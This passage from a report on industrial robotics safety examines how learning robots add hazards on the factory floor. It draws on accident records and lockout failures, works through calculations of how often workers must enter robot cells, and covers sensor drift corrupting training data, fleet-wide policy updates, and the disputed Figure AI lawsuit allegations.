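| How often people stepped in | 3 stoppages and 2 repairs in about 5 hours | Cleared away the bag after every test attempt | At least once in six days | 3.6% of a shift |
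| Did the policy change during production? | No | No, only between test rounds | Not published | Only with new versions |

None of these accounts documents a policy that changed during production. The companies that describe their training recorded data, retrained the policy and then installed it, much as Physical Intelligence did in its RECAP work on factory boxes. AgiBot's 2025 pilot may be an exception, but the public evidence for it is a company announcement.

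Siemens recorded about 15 times as much data as Neuromeka, but its robot did far worse. The comparison is not entirely fair, because loose transparent bags are probably harder to handle than motors and cables. But Neuromeka also left much less for its policies to learn, because it used ordinary programming for every step that didn't vary. Kim and colleagues found π0.5, the VLA that Siemens used, less reliable than their specialised policies. For a factory that needs one task done well, the evidence so far favours using learning only for the steps that ordinary programming can't handle.

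The success rates also depend on who or what checks the results. Neuromeka's detector had marked both bad insertions as successful, so without the operators' checks the company would have recorded no failures. AgiBot's 99.99% could be based on tablets that someone checked or on tasks that the robots' own software marked as complete, which would be much weaker evidence.

Many of the interruptions would have happened even with a better policy. At Neuromeka, all three stoppages came from the solder feeder or missing cables. At Longcheer, the one failure Zhang describes was in communication with a testing machine. Li Long points out that dozens of people work on the same production system, so one faulty robot can hold up the whole line.

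A count of every human intervention would include such interruptions, whatever their cause. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* defines an intervention in its trial at BMW's car plant as any time a person has to pause or reset the robot, with a target of zero per shift. If AgiBot published the same count for its six days, outsiders could tell whether the robots reached 99.99% on their own or with engineers repeatedly fixing problems.

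## Hazards that learning adds on the factory floor

Industrial robots killed and injured factory workers long before robots could learn. Many of the worst accidents happened while someone was inside the cell, the fenced area where a robot works, to fix a fault or clear a jam. People may have to enter a learning robot's cell more often, and the robot can also fail in ways that a robot running a fixed program cannot.

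### The accident record

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in government records. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the victim. In 24, someone was doing maintenance on the robot. The records describe the maintenance in 17 of those cases, 12 of which involved unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

The total depends on what counts as a robot. Layne works at NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute. NIOSH had earlier counted 61 deaths for the shorter period from 1992 to 2015, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*.

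Injuries are far more common. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved at most a week off work. A fifth were for overexertion, such as strains from loading parts, and a tenth were for falls, slips and trips, so a moving robot was not always the cause. Claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards and technology contributed.

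OSHA's *Accident Search Results* lists 20 accidents under the keyword "robot" between January 2019 and February 2024, nine of them fatal. The list is only a rough guide, because one of the deaths was from natural causes and one of the injuries happened while a worker was removing a tyre from its rim. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019.

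### Restarting with someone inside

On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old American worker entered a cell to adjust a sensor. According to OSHA's summary in The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, the worker then told the operator to restart the equipment to check that the problem was fixed. The cell's three robots completed two cycles normally. During the third, the worker stepped into one robot's area, and the robot came down on the worker's head.

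OSHA's *Case Study 2* describes a worker who entered a robot's cage to free its jammed arm. Opening the gate switched the machinery off but did not lock it off. While freeing it, the worker tripped a light-beam sensor, which started the robot's next cycle. The robot struck the worker's arm and injected grease into it.

SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* reports that in December 2024 a robot killed an 18-year-old who was cleaning a sensor inside its enclosure. A coworker, unaware that he was there, had reset the machine from the control panel.

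Layne writes that most of the deaths appeared to involve traditional industrial robots. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) explains that such robots carry out only the tasks that engineers programmed into them, so they do not learn.

No published accident report seems to trace an injury to a policy that was learning on site. This is only slightly reassuring, because so few robots learn on site. If an average of 150,000 industrial robots were at work in the United States during the 26 years Layne covered, the 41 deaths would amount to about one per 95,000 robot-years. At that rate, a thousand learning robots would kill someone about once a century, and at ten times that rate, about once a decade. Accident reports also tend to describe what the victim was doing and rarely what kind of software moved the arm, so investigators could miss the part that learning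 played.

### More reasons to enter the cell

Even ordinary robots need frequent maintenance. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's *Secretary of Labor v. Joon, LLC d/b/a Ajin USA* describes an Alabama factory where robots welded car dashboards. Workers routinely entered the cells to replace worn welding tips and wipe dust off the sensors that detect parts. Before entering, each worker was supposed to hang a personal padlock on the open gate, a procedure called lockout, so that nobody could restart the robots.

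In June 2016, a sensor fault stopped one of the machines. A 20-year-old operator, about three months into the job, went in to help and joined two supervisors and other workers. Nobody had put a lock on the gate. A robot started up and crushed her against another machine, and she died the next day. A security camera had recorded five other entries without a lock in the previous 15 minutes, each with a supervisor present. Managers had been warning one another about the practice since 2014.

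Learning gives people more reasons to enter the robot's workspace. They reset the scene between practice attempts, demonstrate corrections and free the robot from unfamiliar states. Some methods bring them even closer to the robot. In the NVIDIA experiments with HIL-SERL, for example, the operator corrected the arm by pushing it by hand while it was powered.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. It assumes that:

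- the robot has a 30-second cycle and works 500 eight-hour shifts a year
- someone has to enter after 0.2% of cycles with a conventional robot, and after 2% with one that is still learning
- people skip the lockout on 1 entry in 100
- the robot starts up during 1 in 1,000 of the entries without a lockout

| | Conventional | Learning | Learning, lockout skipped twice as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries per shift | 2 | 19 | 19 |
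| Entries per year | 960 | 9,600 | 9,600 |
| Average time between startups with someone inside | 104 years | 10 years | 5 years |

These percentages are illustrative, but the risk rises in proportion to the number of entries whatever the other figures are. The last column is included because frequent entries make it harder to keep up lockout. If each lockout takes three minutes, lockouts take up about six minutes of the conventional robot's shift and 58 minutes of the learning robot's. A supervisor with a production target would be under much more pressure to let workers skip lockout on the learning robot.

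Real accidents show that entering a robot's work area is dangerous, but the claim that learning makes workers enter more often rests partly on reasoning. Lockout would have prevented the Alabama death, as the company admitted in its plea agreement, but people have to do it every time. A gate switch works automatically, but it can be defective, or the gate can close behind the worker. Michigan State University reports that in one Michigan death, the gate had no switch of its own and the key system meant to stop the robot was faulty. In 2019, a worker entered a machine to troubleshoot a laser and closed the interlocked door, and a robot arm then struck the worker and ruptured their intestines, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*.

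It is better to remove the need to enter, with automatic resets or operators who take over from outside the fence. But if an automatic reset fails, someone has to deal with a robot stopped in an unusual position, and a remote operator may not see a colleague kneeling behind a fixture. The lock therefore has to block remote commands as well.

### Movements that workers cannot predict

People who work beside a conventional robot learn where the arm goes and how long it pauses, and some rely on this to reach in between movements. A robot running a learned policy may take a different path when a part is slightly turned, or after an update. It may also stop halfway, appear to have stopped for good, and then try again just as someone reaches in to clear the jam.

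The case for this hazard rests mostly on reasoning. Accidents with conventional robots show that people can misjudge a motionless robot, but also that regular movement does not protect them. The worker who died in March 2018 had just watched two complete cycles. Workers might be more careful around a robot whose movement patterns they don't know, at least until they have seen it operate safely for a few months.

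A safety layer that measures distance or limits speed doesn't depend on anyone predicting the robot's path, but it may detect a person's body and miss a hand. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders and colleagues found 77 robot-related cases between 2015 and 2022 in severe injury reports made to OSHA. They call for collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs, and for measures to reduce finger amputations once contact has occurred.

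A light that shows when the robot may still move would help with the false stop, as would telling workers on the shift that the policy has changed. But both measures rely on workers paying attention to a warning that is nearly always present.

### Training on false readings

Sensors get dirty and tools wear down. In December 2015, a laser-guided vehicle fatally crushed a warehouse worker at a water-bottling plant in Washington State. The Washington State FACE Program's *Automation/Robot Fatality Narrative* (2018) shows the kind of plastic strip that tore from pallet wrapping and often obstructed the vehicles' sensors. Michigan State University describes another death, involving a robot that coworkers said had "issues" when its sensors did not detect a part.

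In those cases, a bad reading gave someone a reason to approach the machine. If the machine is learning, the reading also becomes training data. Suppose a vehicle stops 50 times for plastic strips and each stop lowers its reward. Training could teach it that it is usually safe to keep driving when it gets a blurred reading close to the sensor, but the next such reading might come from a person's sleeve.

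The fault can also build up slowly. Suppose a force sensor drifts so that it reads 0.1 newtons lower every day, and the reward penalises any reading above 8 newtons. Pushing harder makes insertion faster, so training brings the policy close to that limit. When the sensor reads 8 newtons, the real force is 10 newtons after 20 days and 11 after 30. If the pins bend at 10 newtons, the robot has by then been damaging connectors for ten days with nothing unusual in its records.

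A conventional robot that relies on the same faulty sensor would also push too hard, but a technician could fix it by replacing the sensor. The learning robot's policy now includes the harder push, and its training data contains a month of false force readings. Retraining on that data could bring the fault back after the repair.

Experiments support only parts of this chain. Errors in a controller's position estimate can make a robot fail, and policies learn from incorrect rewards. Nobody seems to have published a case in which drift on a factory robot trained its policy in a harmful direction.

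The robot can detect much of the drift by pressing on a known weight before each batch of training, and engineers can then discard any data recorded since the last good check. But a check on a cold morning may miss an error that appears only when the sensor is warm. A second sensor helps if it works differently, since two identical ones in the same dust may drift together. The force limit that protects people should still use its own sensor, because otherwise the limit drifts along with the reward. More checking and cleaning can also mean that people enter the robot's cell more often.

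### One update, many robots

Suppose a retrained policy makes a damaging movement once every 500 cycles. One robot with a 30-second cycle makes that movement about every four hours. If a company sends the same policy to 200 such robots, together they make it 48 times an hour, possibly in factories in different countries.

A fleet also produces evidence faster. Across the fleet, the first damaging movement would come after about 75 seconds on average. But a factory with a single robot sees one only every few hours and may treat it as an odd event, so the company will see the pattern early only if it pools the reports.

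Trying the update on one robot first is likely to catch common faults but can miss rare ones. That robot completes 2,880 cycles in a full day, so a fault that occurs once in 500 cycles has a 99.7% chance of appearing. For a fault that occurs once in 50,000 cycles, the chance is only about 6%. Once the whole fleet had the update, that fault would appear 11 or 12 times a day. A test at one site also won't reveal a fault that depends on another site's lighting or packaging.

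Ordinary software can spread a bug in the same way, but engineers can compare two versions of a program line by line. They cannot tell from a list of changed network parameters what the robot will now do. The supermarket robot's second round of training showed that an update can make a policy worse, but that was one robot in one study. No public report describes a fleet of factory robots hurting people because of a bad policy update.

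A company can also set every robot to return to the old version automatically when forces rise or protective stops become more frequent, but that works only for faults the robots can measure.

### Defects that leave the factory

A defective product can also harm people outside the factory. Operators caught the two bad cables that Neuromeka's success detector had accepted, but a loose power connector in another product could reach a customer's home and overheat.

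If 0.6% of connections are bad, as in Neuromeka's short run, and final inspection catches 95% of them, a line that makes 250,000 connections a year would still ship about 75 bad ones. Defects were accepted in a real deployment, but the customer's injury is hypothetical.

The best protection is an independent inspection, though it can still pass a joint that fails after a year of vibration.

### Heat, blades and stored energy

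Force limits are based on the assumption that the robot is fairly blunt. A push of 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, is harmless when it spreads over a square centimetre of skin. The same push through a blade tip of 0.1 square millimetres produces a thousand times the pressure. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes tests in which the German Aerospace Center used a lightweight robot to drive tools such as knives and screwdrivers into lamb tissue and artificial skin. Without collision detection, the tools penetrated deeply.

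Accidents also provide evidence of hazards in factories. The worker in OSHA's case study had grease forced into an arm, and OSHA's list includes a 2019 accident in which a robot pinned a worker against a heated mould.

Learning makes the tool's movements more varied. A fixed program always points a soldering iron at the same few places, so engineers can shield those places. During exploration or a retry, a policy might hold the iron at an angle nobody planned for. Neuromeka's trial and error on the real robot repeatedly damaged the iron's tip, which shows at least that the tool touched things it should not have.

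Engineers can limit the angles at which the robot may hold the tool, fit a guard that covers the tool when it is away from the workpiece, and switch the tool off when someone comes near. But an iron stays hot for some time after the power goes off. Compressed air and raised loads also store energy, which a protective stop may not release.

### Large humanoids

A humanoid adds the hazard of a fall, and its limbs can carry much more energy than the small arms used beside people at benches. If a hand and forearm with an effective mass of 3 kg swing at 3 m/s, they carry 13.5 joules, about 46 times as much as Neuromeka's faster arm carries at its reduced speed.

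The most detailed public allegations about such forces come from a lawsuit. Robert Gruendel, formerly Figure's head of product safety, filed it in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Kalil (2025), in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, summarises the main claims about the company's robots:

- In impact tests, the Figure 02 produced forces more than 20 times the human pain threshold, enough to fracture an adult's skull.
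- A malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator and left a gash about 6 mm deep, narrowly missing an employee.
- A robot came within two feet (60 cm) of kicking a person in the head.
- Employees stood close to robots without the required barriers or reliable emergency stops, and the company dropped the certification of an emergency stop.

Gruendel says the company dismissed him in September 2025 because he kept raising such concerns, weeks after a raise and a good performance review. A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that he was "terminated for poor performance" and called the allegations "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". None of the claims had gone to trial as of early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

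Both sides have money at stake, and the two near misses remain allegations. The OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, repeats the claims without independent evidence. The claim about force tests should be the easiest to settle, since it depends on whether the measurements exist. Even if every claim is true, the public accounts do not identify the malfunction's cause. Figure's robots run a learned policy, but a broken sensor or an ordinary software bug could also make a robot punch a refrigerator.

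Gruendel also says that when he joined, the company had no proper system for reporting incidents. Without one, nobody learns from near misses, and a company can sincerely believe its safety record is clean even if it isn't. This matters more as the number of robots grows. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said in November 2026 that the company had well over a thousand robots on a campus with 700 to 800 staff.

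For now, the best protection is keeping people at a distance from the robot with a barrier. This also conflicts more than any other protection with the purpose of humanoids, which companies sell as machines that can work where people do.

### Could learning make factories safer?

Robots can prevent injuries by taking over dangerous work. In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) compared US regions with different numbers of robots. Regions where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher had about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers. But they also had more deaths related to drugs and alcohol and more mental health problems. Total injuries could also fall even if rare, fatal ones became more common.

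The great majority of those robots were conventional. Learning could extend the benefit to jobs that vary too much for a fixed program, such as handling sharp scrap or soldering cables that lie differently each time. This may take longer for some of the most dangerous work. The National Safety Council (NSC), an American non-profit, says that safety robots for construction, mining and logging take longer to develop and test, and that only large industrial operators can currently get them.

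Learning could also help a robot react to surprises. A robot running a fixed program without added sensors will keep swinging its arm even if a person is in the way. In Thumm and Althoff's simulated experiment, the shielded robot learned to go around someone who blocked its way. A robot with such a policy might have avoided the worker in the Alabama cell. But the shield, rather than the policy, made the simulated robot safe, and a padlock on the Alabama cell's gate would have protected the worker with either kind of controller.

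The stronger argument is that learning could reduce how often people enter the cell. In the calculation above, someone had to enter the learning robot's cell after 2% of its cycles. If the robot learned to clear 95% of those problems by itself, entries would fall from 19 a shift to about one, half as many as for the conventional robot. A factory can check this by counting how often people enter each cell before and after it installs a learned policy. The count has to include visits to clean sensors and refill feeders.
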